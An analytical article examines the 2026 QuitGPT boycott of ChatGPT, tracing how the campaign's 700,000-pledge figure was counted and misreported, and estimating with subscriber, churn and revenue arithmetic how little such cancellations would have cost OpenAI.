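# QuitGPT's 700,000 pledges and what happened to ChatGPT's subscribers and users

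## The QuitGPT campaign and what was known in February 2026

QuitGPT is a consumer boycott of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released in November 2022. Activists launched it in early February 2026 over political donations by OpenAI's president and the use of an OpenAI model by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. By the end of the month, the press was reporting that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions. That figure counted everyone who had joined the campaign or shared it online, whether or not they cancelled, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many paid plans ended as a result. Outside data show a burst of app deletions after OpenAI struck a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, but too much else was happening in those weeks to say how many QuitGPT caused.

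### Who started it, and what they asked people to do

As of 17 February, QuitGPT's organisers described themselves on the campaign's website as "democracy activists" who fear that AI companies are helping authoritarianism in the United States. Some have spoken publicly and others remain anonymous. The campaign spread mostly through Reddit and Instagram. The actor Mark Ruffalo gave it a large boost, and his posts about it drew millions of likes, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026).

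Another boycott also promoted QuitGPT. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor and podcaster, ran a campaign that month called Resist and Unsubscribe, which asked people to drop subscriptions to big technology companies' services, including Amazon Prime. Its website sent visitors on to QuitGPT, recommending it to anyone who was only going to do one thing. The site's reason, which it credits to the QuitGPT team, was that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy.

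QuitGPT's request was easy to follow. Paying users should cancel their subscriptions, everyone else should stop using ChatGPT and delete the app, and both groups should tell other people. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, made the same request in a Guardian column, which Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* excerpts. He argued that the great boycotts worked because anyone could easily switch to another brand of coffee or beer. QuitGPT's organisers suggested switching to smaller AI services that they considered more private (Confer, Alpine and Lumo) or, failing those, to Google's Gemini or Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They advised strongly against Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

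The organisers argued that a boycott could hurt OpenAI because ChatGPT's lead was fragile. They said that ChatGPT was already losing market share, that OpenAI was losing three times what it earned, and that ChatGPT's users were young, progressive and often unaware of alternatives. They thought that making an example of the biggest chatbot would make other chief executives think twice about backing President Trump, even if the boycott didn't ruin OpenAI. That argument depends heavily on the boycott's size, since one too small to detect in OpenAI's accounts wouldn't deter other companies.

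### The donation

On 2 January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported that MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, had raised $102 million in the second half of 2025. Super PACs are US political committees that can accept donations of any size. The article attributed $25 million of the total to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. That was nearly a quarter of what the group raised between 1 July and 22 December, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* (2026). The Independent (2026) found in the filings that Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million on the same day in September.

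Brockman's largest federal contribution until then had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. The article also reported that the couple gave another $25 million that autumn to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by people in the AI industry.

QuitGPT summarised this by calling OpenAI's executives "Trump's biggest donors". That is true of the filing for the second half of 2025, when the Brockmans gave more to MAGA Inc. than anyone else, and $5 million more than the operator of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com. It is not true of 2025 as a whole, when Crypto.com's parent company gave $30 million, which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists as the largest donation. The organisers acknowledge this in the questions and answers on their site, which include the $30 million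 figure.

QuitGPT's organisers are less careful about whose money it was. Their site compares the Brockmans' gift with gifts from other AI companies, and it describes OpenAI itself as the top spender behind an AI super PAC. OpenAI disputed this in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), dated 1 June, saying that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. By that account, OpenAI passed no subscription money to MAGA Inc. A boycotter could reply that subscriptions make OpenAI more valuable, which makes its president richer. Both can be true, and how much the second matters is a moral judgement that usage figures can't settle.

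### The résumé-screening tool

The other main ground emerged in late January, when the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, published its yearly list of AI uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found more than 200 entries, 25 of them new from ICE. One of these was an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool", which ICE had begun using that month. It uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to review and score job applicants' résumés.

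The department classified the tool as high-impact. Under the Trump administration's rules, that label covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Testing, an impact assessment, an independent review and a monitoring plan were still in progress. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though FedScoop could not tell whether it was the same tool.

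This connection is narrower than some of the coverage implied. The tool helps ICE hire people and does not select anyone for arrest. FedScoop reported which model the tool runs on but did not report a contract between ICE and OpenAI, although one later article referred to an "ICE contract controversy". QuitGPT's statement that an OpenAI model powers the screening tool is accurate. Federal agents had been involved in two high-profile killings in the preceding weeks, and for people already angry about ICE, the connection was evidently enough reason to join the campaign.

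The site also listed complaints about users losing touch with reality after long conversations with the chatbot, emotional dependence on it, OpenAI's plans for advertising, the electricity its data centres use, and its move away from its nonprofit origins. Many people had other grievances, about the retirement of the popular GPT-4o model or the preachy tone of its successor, which makes it harder to attribute any departure to the boycott.

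The campaign's demand was surprisingly small given its many grounds for the boycott. The organisers promised to stop pushing the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, to Republicans and to the technology industry's super PAC. They did not require OpenAI to withdraw the ICE tool or to do anything about advertising or mental health. They aimed the demand at individuals, and OpenAI's June statement left employees free to donate as they liked, so company policy still permitted the donations the campaign wanted to end.

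### Paying, using and leaving

OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT and charges for better ones. ChatGPT Plus, the plan QuitGPT talked about most, costs $20 a month. Other plans cost less or more, and companies buy access for their staff. Around the start of March, FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, the great majority of whom pay nothing.

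With a product like this, "quitting" can mean several things, and it is worth being fussy about them.

A **pledge** is a stated intention to cancel or to stop using ChatGPT. It costs nothing to make and nothing to forget.

A **cancellation** ends a paid plan, so only a paying user can make one. The plan normally runs to the end of the period already paid for, so someone who cancelled on 10 February could still have been a subscriber in early March. The account then reverts to the free version, and its owner can keep using ChatGPT every day.

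An **uninstall** removes the app from a phone. Free and paying users can both do it, but a subscriber who does nothing else will keep paying $20 a month and can still open ChatGPT in a web browser. Months later, in August, the technology site Engadget published *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)* (Božović, 2026), a guide to both cancelling the subscription and deleting the account.

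Somebody can also just use ChatGPT less, which involves no pledge, no cancellation and no uninstall.

Companies and analysts track subscriptions with measures such as **churn**, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period (usually a month), and **net subscriber growth**, the number of sign-ups minus cancellations. If a service starts the month with 1,000 subscribers, loses 50 and gains 80, its churn is 5% and its net growth is 30. If a boycott doubled cancellations to 100 while an unrelated new feature raised sign-ups to 130, churn would rise to 10% but net growth would still be 30. An outsider who saw only the subscriber total would not notice the extra cancellations.

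**Daily, weekly and monthly active users** are the people who used the service at least once in that day, week or month. Counts over longer periods are less sensitive to changes in how often people use the service. Someone who used to open ChatGPT every day and now opens it only on Sundays drops out of six of the seven daily counts each week but stays in every weekly and monthly count. A subscriber who cancels but uses the free version just as often doesn't change any of the three.

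### What reporters could and could not find out

Reporters were able to check the campaign's grievances because donations to super PACs are on file with the Federal Election Commission and the Homeland Security list is public. The size of the boycott was harder to check because the number came from the campaign and OpenAI held the data needed to test it.

Sources described the 700,000 figure in different ways. QuitGPT's site gave it as the number of people who "have taken action", which a footnote defined as sharing on social media or joining on the website. Futurism (2026) wrote of 700,000 "supporters". An appeal that circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* described them as having "joined" the boycott. The version that lasted was in Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026), where Amanda Caswell wrote that, according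 to the campaign, over 700,000 users had pledged to cancel their Plus subscriptions. Caswell added that the numbers came from the organisers and had not been independently verified. But the headline describes users as already leaving, and the last paragraph refers to "700,000 cancellations", both without that caveat.

TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported a much smaller number at the same time. According to the organisers, more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on the website saying they had cancelled or would cancel, which is about one fortieth of 700,000. This number is much closer to what most readers would understand by a pledge to cancel, though it still combines people who had already cancelled with people who only meant to. TechRadar noted that the numbers were difficult to verify and that OpenAI had not responded publicly to the campaign.

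In mid-February, nobody outside OpenAI could say how many of the 700,000 had ever paid for ChatGPT or how many had stopped paying. Some may not have used it at all, since sharing a post doesn't require a ChatGPT account.

Opinions on whether the campaign would matter were also cautious. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University who studies activism, told MIT Technology Review in February that cancelled subscriptions rarely change how a company behaves unless enough people join in. Caswell was blunter in the earlier of the two Tom's Guide pieces, writing that "loud doesn't always equal large" and pointing out that millions of people had by then built ChatGPT into their work. The organisers also thought that scale was what counted. The disagreement was over whether they had it or could get it, and the evidence available in February did not help answer that.

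### The events up to early March

The boycott did not have the month to itself. These are the dates that matter for reading any chart of ChatGPT's users in early 2026:

- **Early February:** QuitGPT launches. Galloway's Resist and Unsubscribe campaign runs during the same month.
- **8 February:** Anthropic runs advertisements during the Super Bowl, the most-watched broadcast of the American year. They make fun of chatbots that slip adverts into their answers, just as OpenAI is bringing advertising to ChatGPT.
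- **26 February:** Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms for the military use of its models. As FOX 13 reported, it had wanted legal guarantees against two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without human oversight.
- **27–28 February:** OpenAI announces its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks (the "Pentagon deal" from here on).

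QuitGPT responded at once with a statement, quoted by Euronews (2026) on 2 March, that accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of having "swooped in" within hours to accept a corrupt deal. The organisers said the deal let the Pentagon use OpenAI's technology for "any lawful purpose", including killer robots and mass surveillance. Altman had said when he announced the deal that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

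The disputed Pentagon contract gave the boycott a new and much more famous grievance. A person who deleted ChatGPT on 1 March might have done so because of QuitGPT, or because of the Pentagon news, without having heard of the campaign or of Greg Brockman's $25 million.

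## What the 700,000 figure counted

QuitGPT's 700,000 figure was most likely made up largely of social media shares. Probably tens of thousands of people had told the campaign that they were cancelling. These conclusions come from tracing the figure from the headlines to the wording on the campaign's own site, any footnote, and the list of actions that raise the total, then checking whether one person could be counted more than once and whether the campaign had given a narrower count.

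### The banner and its footnote

QuitGPT changed the banner on its home page during the campaign's first weeks. In a copy of the site from 3 February, the banner gave the number of people who "have joined the boycott", with no explanation. In a copy from 17 February, the wording was "have taken action", with the footnote about sharing or joining. The later wording is vaguer but more accurate, since few people would say that sharing a post amounts to joining a boycott.

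Both copies are unofficial and contain the words around the counter but not the number, so neither proves that the footnote applied to the 700,000. *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026), published by the South Korean newspaper Financial News on 18 February, reported the organisers' claim that more than 700,000 people had declared their participation through the website or social media. That claim applies the footnote's definition to the number, one day after the date of the copy.

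Reporters who wrote about the campaign earlier that month may have seen the older banner, which would explain why "joined" appears so often. Townhall, a conservative news site, wrote that about 700,000 people had joined the campaign, citing QuitGPT's website.

### Which actions raised the total

People could take part in QuitGPT by sharing a post, without cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. Futurism found that the site listed spreading the word as one of the ways to take part. In the last week of February, a visitor to the site described its sign-up form in a comment under *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*. Visitors could tick several boxes, and only one of them said "I cancelled my subscription". The commenter understood the footnote to mean that the total included everyone who had ticked any box.

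The 700,000 figure could include subscribers who had cancelled, subscribers who meant to cancel but forgot, free users who promised to stop using ChatGPT, and people who had never used it but shared Mark Ruffalo's post, all counted equally.

The count also missed people who cancelled without telling the campaign. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer, cancelled his $20 plan over Greg Brockman's donation. When an OpenAI survey asked what would have kept him as a customer, he wrote "Don't support the fascist regime", according to Futurism. The campaign would have known about him only if he had also signed up or shared something. The boycott could therefore have caused more than 700,000 cancellations, although it would take a great many uncounted ones to offset all the people counted for sharing.

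### Counting one person more than once

Neither copy of the site explains how the campaign dealt with duplicates, and the site's design made them likely. Anyone who joined got the message "You're In. Welcome to the movement. Now spread the word." Anyone who then spread the word had done both of the things in the footnote. To avoid counting them twice, the campaign would have had to match an entry on its form to a social media account, but a share count doesn't identify who shared.

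Share counts can also include the same person more than once. Financial News described QuitGPT posts spreading on X, Instagram and Bluesky. Someone who filled in the form and shared a campaign post on all three could have added four to the total without having a subscription to cancel. Some people also share a post to argue with it.

Overlap between the form and the shares probably added little to the number in February. The organisers told reporters of about 17,000 sign-ups, and if that was everyone who had used the form, counting all of them twice would have added only 17,000. Repeat sharing could have added far more, but outsiders have no good way to estimate how much.

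### The narrower counts

Like TechRadar with its 17,000 pledges to cancel, Tom's Guide reported a narrower count. In the earlier of its two February articles, it wrote that organisers claimed "tens of thousands" had signed up to quit their subscriptions, and separately that 700,000 had committed to the boycott.

The 17,000 may have been everyone who filled in the form. In that case, TechRadar's description is too narrow, because the form had other boxes, and about 98% of the 700,000 came from social media. Or the 17,000 may have been only the people who ticked a box about cancelling, in which case the other 683,000 did something else. Either way, people who told the campaign they had cancelled or would cancel made up at most about 2.4% of the total. Even if "tens of thousands" meant 99,000, they would have made up 14%.

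According to Financial News, one of Ruffalo's Instagram posts had more than 40 million views and 2 million likes by 18 February. Several hundred thousand shares are easy to believe with an audience that large, so a gap this size doesn't mean the organisers invented anything.

The organisers later told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, that four and a half million people had joined the movement and that they had "directly caused over 200,000 subscription cancellations" (*Raving Against the Machine*, 2026). That is roughly one cancellation for every 22 people who joined. They didn't explain how they arrived at the estimate, and Psst.org said it had not verified the figures. But campaigns rarely understate their own success, so the estimate suggests that even the organisers thought far fewer people had cancelled than had joined.

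If the same proportion had held in February, 700,000 people would have meant about 31,000 cancellations. This estimate is rough, partly because the campaign had changed its definition by then, but it is in the same range as the pledges.

### Why the organisers counted broadly

The organisers came closest to explaining the figure in the same interview. They said that one of their first Instagram posts got 20 million views, and that they then moved much of their early effort to social media. They credited this with the campaign's early growth, and described people who came in through social media as having "formally joined".

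That fits their view of how the boycott would work. They believed many users didn't know about other chatbots, so telling people about the alternatives was part of the boycott itself. A count of cancellations would also have left out everyone who quit the free version. The campaign also had no way to check whether anyone had really cancelled, whereas social media platforms display share counts.

These are decent reasons for publishing a count of supporters, but much weaker ones for leaving the number of reported cancellations off the banner, since the form asked about cancellations. The commenter who described the tick boxes wanted to see that number, or the number of people committing not to pay for ChatGPT in future.

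The narrower number also mattered more to the campaign's own theory of how the boycott would work. Rutger Bregman's appeal said that investors were watching OpenAI's subscriber numbers "like hawks", and sharing a post doesn't change those numbers. In a newsletter about his own campaign, quoted in MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, Scott Galloway argued that even a small number of "unsubscribers" could noticeably slow the technology companies' subscription growth. If he was right, a small but reliable count would have been enough for QuitGPT.

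### From 700,000 to four million

The total rose quickly at first. *Mark Ruffalo vs. OpenAI* (Waghela, 2026), a post on an entertainment blog, put it at over 200,000 on 9 February. The blog isn't a strong source, but if the figure is right, the campaign added half a million people in four days, while Ruffalo's posts were spreading.

By the last week of February the total was 1.2 million, according to a forum thread whose commenters were still waiting to see what Anthropic would decide "by Friday", 27 February. The campaign had therefore added about half a million people before OpenAI announced the Pentagon deal.

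The total grew much faster after the deal. On 2 March, Farrant (2026) put it at more than 1.5 million in the Euronews article *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. Three days later, TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* (2026) quoted a banner that read "2.5M+ have taken action as part of the boycott".

The count then grew more slowly. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) put it at over four million on 22 April, and the site still showed four million when Tom's Guide published *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* on 10 June.

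| Date (2026) | Number | What the source said these people had done | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | over 200,000 | Joined the boycott | Waghela |
| Mid-February | over 17,000 (separate, narrower count) | Signed a pledge on the site saying they had cancelled or would cancel | TechRadar |
| 13 February | over 700,000 | Supported the boycott | Futurism |
| 18 February | over 700,000 | Declared their participation on the site or on social media | Financial News |
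| Last week of February | over 1.2 million | Joined the boycott, by ticking any of the boxes | *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* |
| 2 March | over 1.5 million | Cancelled, shared messages or signed up | Farrant |
| 5 March | over 2.5 million | Taken action, by an estimate that drew partly on app data | TechRounder |
| 22 April | over 4 million | Signed the petition | The New Arab |
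| By 7 May | 4.5 million | Joined through social media and the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |
| 10 June | 4 million | Taken action, by an estimate that drew partly on app data | Tom's Guide |

The organisers' figure in May was half a million higher than the one on their site a month later. They may have updated the banner rarely, but the mismatch suggests that neither number was an exact tally. A running total of actions also wouldn't fall when people changed their minds, so somebody who cancelled in February and resubscribed in April would still have "taken action".

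### App data in the total

By early March, QuitGPT had changed its definition, and its site described the total as an estimate based on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data", according to TechRounder. TechRounder is a weak source for this, as its article begins "You're right to call out the context", which reads like a pasted chatbot reply. But Tom's Guide quoted the same definition from the site in June.

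The first two components were much the same as in February. The third was new, and because of it the total can't be used as independent evidence that people had stopped using ChatGPT.

Suppose a campaign has a million sign-ups and shares, and an analytics company estimates that 300,000 more people than usual deleted an app that week. The campaign adds the two numbers and announces that 1.3 million people have taken action. A reporter then writes that 1.3 million people have joined the boycott and cites the 300,000 deletions as evidence. The reporter has used the same 300,000 people both as part of the claim and as evidence for it.

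The second problem is that app data cover everyone who left, including people who had never heard of QuitGPT. Counting them among people who acted "as part of the boycott" assumes that the boycott was their reason, which is what an outsider would want to find out. The campaign's spokesperson was more careful when The New Arab asked about the jump in uninstalls after the Pentagon deal, saying it was "not possible to say exactly" that the movement had played a part. That answer is hard to reconcile with adding app data to the campaign count.

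The site's description didn't name the data provider or give the number of people in each category, so readers cannot subtract the app data to get a figure comparable with February's 700,000. The change also makes the growth harder to interpret. On 2 March, Farrant still described the total as people who had cancelled, shared messages or signed up, and did not mention app data. If the definition changed between then and 5 March, some of the million added to the total in those three days may have been uninstalls that the campaign had not counted before.

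### How "taken action" became "ditching"

The best-known misreading probably began when Tom's Guide merged two numbers. Amanda Caswell's first article for the site distinguished the tens of thousands of people who had signed up to quit from the 700,000. Her second article left out the smaller number and reported 700,000 pledges to cancel, which the headline described as people "ditching" ChatGPT.

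Publications kept repeating that version after the number was out of date. In April, The New Arab wrote of 700,000 users pledging to cancel subscriptions "in February alone". On 17 June, *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), from the public relations news site Everything-PR, reported over 700,000 pledges "from ChatGPT subscribers to cancel their accounts". This wording described everyone who pledged as a paying customer, which the campaign had never said. The figure was also four months out of date, and QuitGPT's own total had by then reached four million.

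Some sources also misdescribed later totals. FOX 13 accurately described the 2.5 million as people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called them "signatures". Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*, said they had all chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch to another AI model.

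The introduction to Psst.org's interview credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. A few paragraphs later, the organisers put cancellations at a little over 200,000, about one twentieth as many.

### Did 1.5 million people cancel?

MediaPost, which covers advertising and marketing, made the most specific claim. Its early March commentary cited QuitGPT's website for the figure of 2.5 million people taking some action, "with 1.5 million canceling paid subscriptions". The writer had just moved from ChatGPT to Claude and claimed to be one of the 1.5 million.

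This is almost certainly a mistake. On 2 March, the campaign's whole total was 1.5 million, including people who had only shared a message. A few days later it was 2.5 million. The writer most likely found the old and new totals in separate places and assumed the smaller one counted only people who had cancelled. FOX 13 and TechRounder both reported the 2.5 million figure at about the same time, and neither gave a separate number for cancellations.

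The organisers' interview is stronger evidence against the claim. If their website had counted 1.5 million cancelled plans in early March, they would hardly have claimed a little over 200,000 when listing their achievements two months later.

The organisers have since used the looser language themselves. By September they were running a second campaign, against the AI industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. The campaign's website, *Bleeding the Future*, describes QuitGPT as the boycott that "inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT".

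## How large an effect 700,000 cancellations would have been

If all 700,000 people had cancelled a $20 ChatGPT Plus plan, OpenAI would have lost about 1.4% of its consumer subscribers and less than 1% of its revenue. The real loss was probably much smaller, since most of those people had only shared something and most ChatGPT users don't pay. Even if all 700,000 had cancelled, normal growth would have made up the loss in about two weeks, although OpenAI's staff would have seen cancellations jump.

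### The arithmetic

Estimating the effect requires OpenAI's subscriber total and revenue. On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), put annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. These are company figures that outsiders can't check.

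If everyone in the campaign's count had cancelled a Plus plan, OpenAI would have lost $14 million a month (700,000 × $20), or $168 million a year, which is 0.84% of $20 billion. But some of those subscribers would have left during the year anyway. At the usual cancellation rate, worked out below, the loss over twelve months would be nearer $140 million.

A more realistic assumption is that people in the campaign paid for ChatGPT at the same rate as its users in general, which was 5.6% (50 million of 900 million). About 39,000 of the 700,000 would then have been subscribers, and OpenAI would have lost about $0.8 million a month if they all cancelled. The actual rate could be higher or lower. People who join a boycott of a subscription are probably more likely than most to have one, but people who only shared a post may be less likely.

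If the 17,000 people who pledged to cancel all had Plus plans and went through with it, OpenAI lost $0.34 million a month.

| Assumption | Cancellations | Share of 50 million subscribers | Lost per month | Lost per year | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the count cancelled | 700,000 | 1.4% | $14 million | $168 million | 0.84% |
| The organisers' later estimate, from May | 200,000 | 0.4% | $4 million | $48 million | 0.24% |
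| People in the count paid at the average rate, and all payers cancelled | 39,000 | 0.08% | $0.8 million | $9.3 million | 0.05% |
| Only the early sign-ups cancelled | 17,000 | 0.03% | $0.34 million | $4.1 million | 0.02% |

The organisers' estimate of "over 200,000" cancellations may come from the same kind of calculation. Their count was between 4 and 4.5 million at the time, and 5% of that is 200,000 to 225,000. If so, the figure is an estimate of how many subscribers the campaign might have reached and is no evidence that they cancelled.

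All of these sums use the Plus price of $20 a month, which was a reasonable choice in February. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, relayed a report that OpenAI had 44 million Plus subscribers in 2025 and 3 million on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. A few people pay $200 a month for Pro, so OpenAI loses as much revenue when one of them cancels as when ten Plus subscribers do.

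### Growth and ordinary cancellations

The Information, a technology news site, put the number of weekly users paying for ChatGPT in July 2025 at 35 million. The number grew to 50 million by late February, so the net gain averaged about 66,000 subscribers a day. At that rate, losing 700,000 would have erased ten or eleven days of growth.

The July and February figures aren't exactly comparable, because a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2025) described the 35 million as people on Plus or Pro, while the February total presumably includes Go. If we start instead from the 47 million Plus and Go subscribers of 2025, and assume that was a year-end figure, ChatGPT gained about 52,000 subscribers a day, and 700,000 cancellations would have set it back about two weeks.

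The 700,000 cancellations can also be compared with the number of subscribers who leave in a normal month. The best recent evidence comes from YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which used emailed receipts from a panel of US consumers. Of the 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not for Claude at the end of December 2025, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. That is an average monthly churn of 1 − 0.804^(1/6), or about 3.6%. At that rate, 50 million subscribers would mean 1.8 million cancellations a month.

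This baseline is imperfect because the six months include the boycott, YipitData warns that it may have missed some cancellations, and American subscribers may not behave like those elsewhere. But estimates from before the boycott are similar. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reported that 68% of paying users remained after a year, equivalent to losing 3.2% a month. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* described older card data in which 71% remained after six months, equivalent to losing about 5.5% a month. So a normal month probably had between 1.6 million and 2.8 million cancellations.

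(The highest estimate is also the oldest. When OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers in late 2023, Appfigures (2023) could compare ChatGPT's mobile revenue with the previous month's without new customers muddying the comparison, and put churn at 14%. That rested on roughly two weeks of data, when the product was a year old.)

OpenAI would normally lose 1.8 million subscribers in a month, so another 700,000 cancellations would have raised monthly churn from 3.6% to 5%. The campaign reached 700,000 pledges within about two weeks of its launch, and OpenAI would normally lose around 840,000 subscribers in that time. If every pledge had been an extra cancellation, cancellations over those two weeks would have nearly doubled, and anyone watching OpenAI's internal figures would have noticed. An extra 39,000 would have been about 2% of a normal month's cancellations, which is easy to mistake for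 noise.

Outsiders might also have detected 700,000 cancellations, though they could plausibly have missed a modest boycott. YipitData's panel had about 43,000 ChatGPT subscribers, including those who also paid for Claude, and roughly 1,560 of them would cancel in an ordinary month. If 700,000 people, or 1.4% of all subscribers, had quit over the boycott, the panel would have had about 600 more cancellations. Chance typically moves such a count by only about 40. With 39,000 people quitting, the panel would have had only 34 more cancellations. These numbers are on the low side, because a mostly American boycott would show up more strongly in an American panel.

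OpenAI announced on 27 February that January and February were on track to be its biggest months ever for new subscribers, but it gave no figure for cancellations.

OpenAI was also expecting far more people to give up Plus. According to The Information, it forecast at the start of the year that Plus subscribers would fall by 80% to about 9 million, as people moved to the cheaper Go plan with advertising. That is a drop of about 35 million, or fifty times 700,000. Most of those people would still be paying something, but a company planning for that is unlikely to be alarmed by the revenue lost from a 1.4% fall in subscribers.

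### Alberto Romero's ten million

In early March, after the Pentagon deal, Alberto Romero used his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, to work through a deliberately drastic scenario in which ten million people left ChatGPT. He assumed that 5% of them paid, which gave 500,000 lost subscribers and about $10 million a month in lost revenue. He put the loss at 0.33% of OpenAI's 2026 target of roughly $30 billion.

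The percentage should be 0.4%, since $10 million a month is $120 million a year. The correction doesn't affect his conclusion that the boycott was "a rounding error in OpenAI's business". He thought OpenAI would have to lose that many subscribers every month for a year before anyone raised it in a discussion of quarterly earnings. That would be six million people, or 12% of its subscribers, and by the end of the year its monthly revenue would be $120 million lower.

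His scenario also shows that the other 9.5 million matter little to revenue. OpenAI pays for the computing power used to answer free users' questions, so their leaving could save it money in the short run. But it would lose an audience for advertising and people who might have subscribed later.

Romero's other benchmark is less convincing. In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, groups of 20 people abandoned an agreed convention once a quarter of the group pushed for a new one. Romero applied that threshold to ChatGPT's 900 million users, which gives 225 million people. But the people in the experiment were rewarded for coordinating with each other, whereas someone can switch to Claude whatever chatbot their friends use. Romero acknowledged that the threshold for abandoning a product might be lower.

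### Why the organisers thought a small boycott could work

Rutger Bregman used historical examples to argue for "narrow and easy" boycotts. In his Guardian column, he cited the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023. Elsewhere he compared QuitGPT to the Montgomery bus boycott, which targeted one bus company in one city rather than all of American segregation.

The ease of leaving ChatGPT is a good explanation of why people might join a boycott, but it doesn't explain why a small boycott would succeed. Most of Montgomery's Black residents stayed off the buses for more than a year, so that boycott was very large relative to the bus company. And if leaving ChatGPT takes ten seconds, people can return just as quickly.

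The smaller the boycott, the more it matters whether OpenAI was fragile, as Bregman claimed. He said its market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year and that it was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026. The market share figures match those Romero gives for mobile apps in the United States, but ChatGPT gained millions of paying subscribers over much of the same period. Losing another $168 million would have increased a $14 billion loss by 1.2%.

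The organisers have a stronger case on growth. OpenAI was adding a net two million or so subscribers a month, so losing 700,000 in one month would have cut that month's growth by about a third, though they made up only 1.4% of all subscribers. Investors who value a company for its growth might care about that, especially if they expected the slowdown to continue. With 39,000 cancellations, the cut would have been about 2%.

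Scott Galloway took the investor argument furthest, arguing in a video described by Attack of the Fanboy that the effects of OpenAI losing subscribers could spread through the stock market and threaten a downturn that might sway the president. Some evidence suggests that investors are nervous about OpenAI. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the company had missed several monthly sales targets and was struggling with subscriber defections. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% the next day, according to *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026).

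But the Journal linked the missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and business customers. OpenAI had also missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before QuitGPT existed. Bad news about growth can clearly move share prices, but a boycott of this size would not necessarily have produced news that bad.

The organisers also told Psst.org that their 200,000 cancellations had taken $1.5 billion off OpenAI's market value. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so they can't have observed this. They probably multiplied lost revenue by the ratio of OpenAI's value to its sales. OpenAI's February funding round valued it at $730 billion before the new money, about 36 times its annualised revenue, and 36 times the $48 million in lost annual revenue is $1.7 billion. The loss is the same 0.24% whether measured against OpenAI's revenue or its value. It would be proportionally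 greater for the value only if investors took the cancellations as a sign of more to come.

Galloway's own campaign had a similar counter, which showed $248 million a year withdrawn from the companies on its list. Stoller explained in *Your spend as a ‘weapon’* (2026) that Galloway calculated this figure by assuming that 5% of page views led to cancellations worth $30 a month. Galloway said that most economic strikes don't work, and that companies were discussing his campaign in the cafeteria but not yet in the boardroom.

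The campaign could have affected OpenAI's reputation even if revenue barely moved. In VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), the computer scientist Frank van Harmelen argued that a campaign would be useful because a company like OpenAI cares about its image, as Shell and the airline KLM do. The campaign's count is a better measure of its effect on reputation than on revenue, since sharing the campaign also spreads the criticism.

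A bad reputation can also lose OpenAI customers who pay much more than a Plus subscriber. In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers described a supporter at the University of Edinburgh who had gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. A Plus plan brings in $240 a year, so if the university agreed, it would cost OpenAI as much as 4,000 cancelled subscriptions.

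## What app data showed about uninstalls, downloads and daily use

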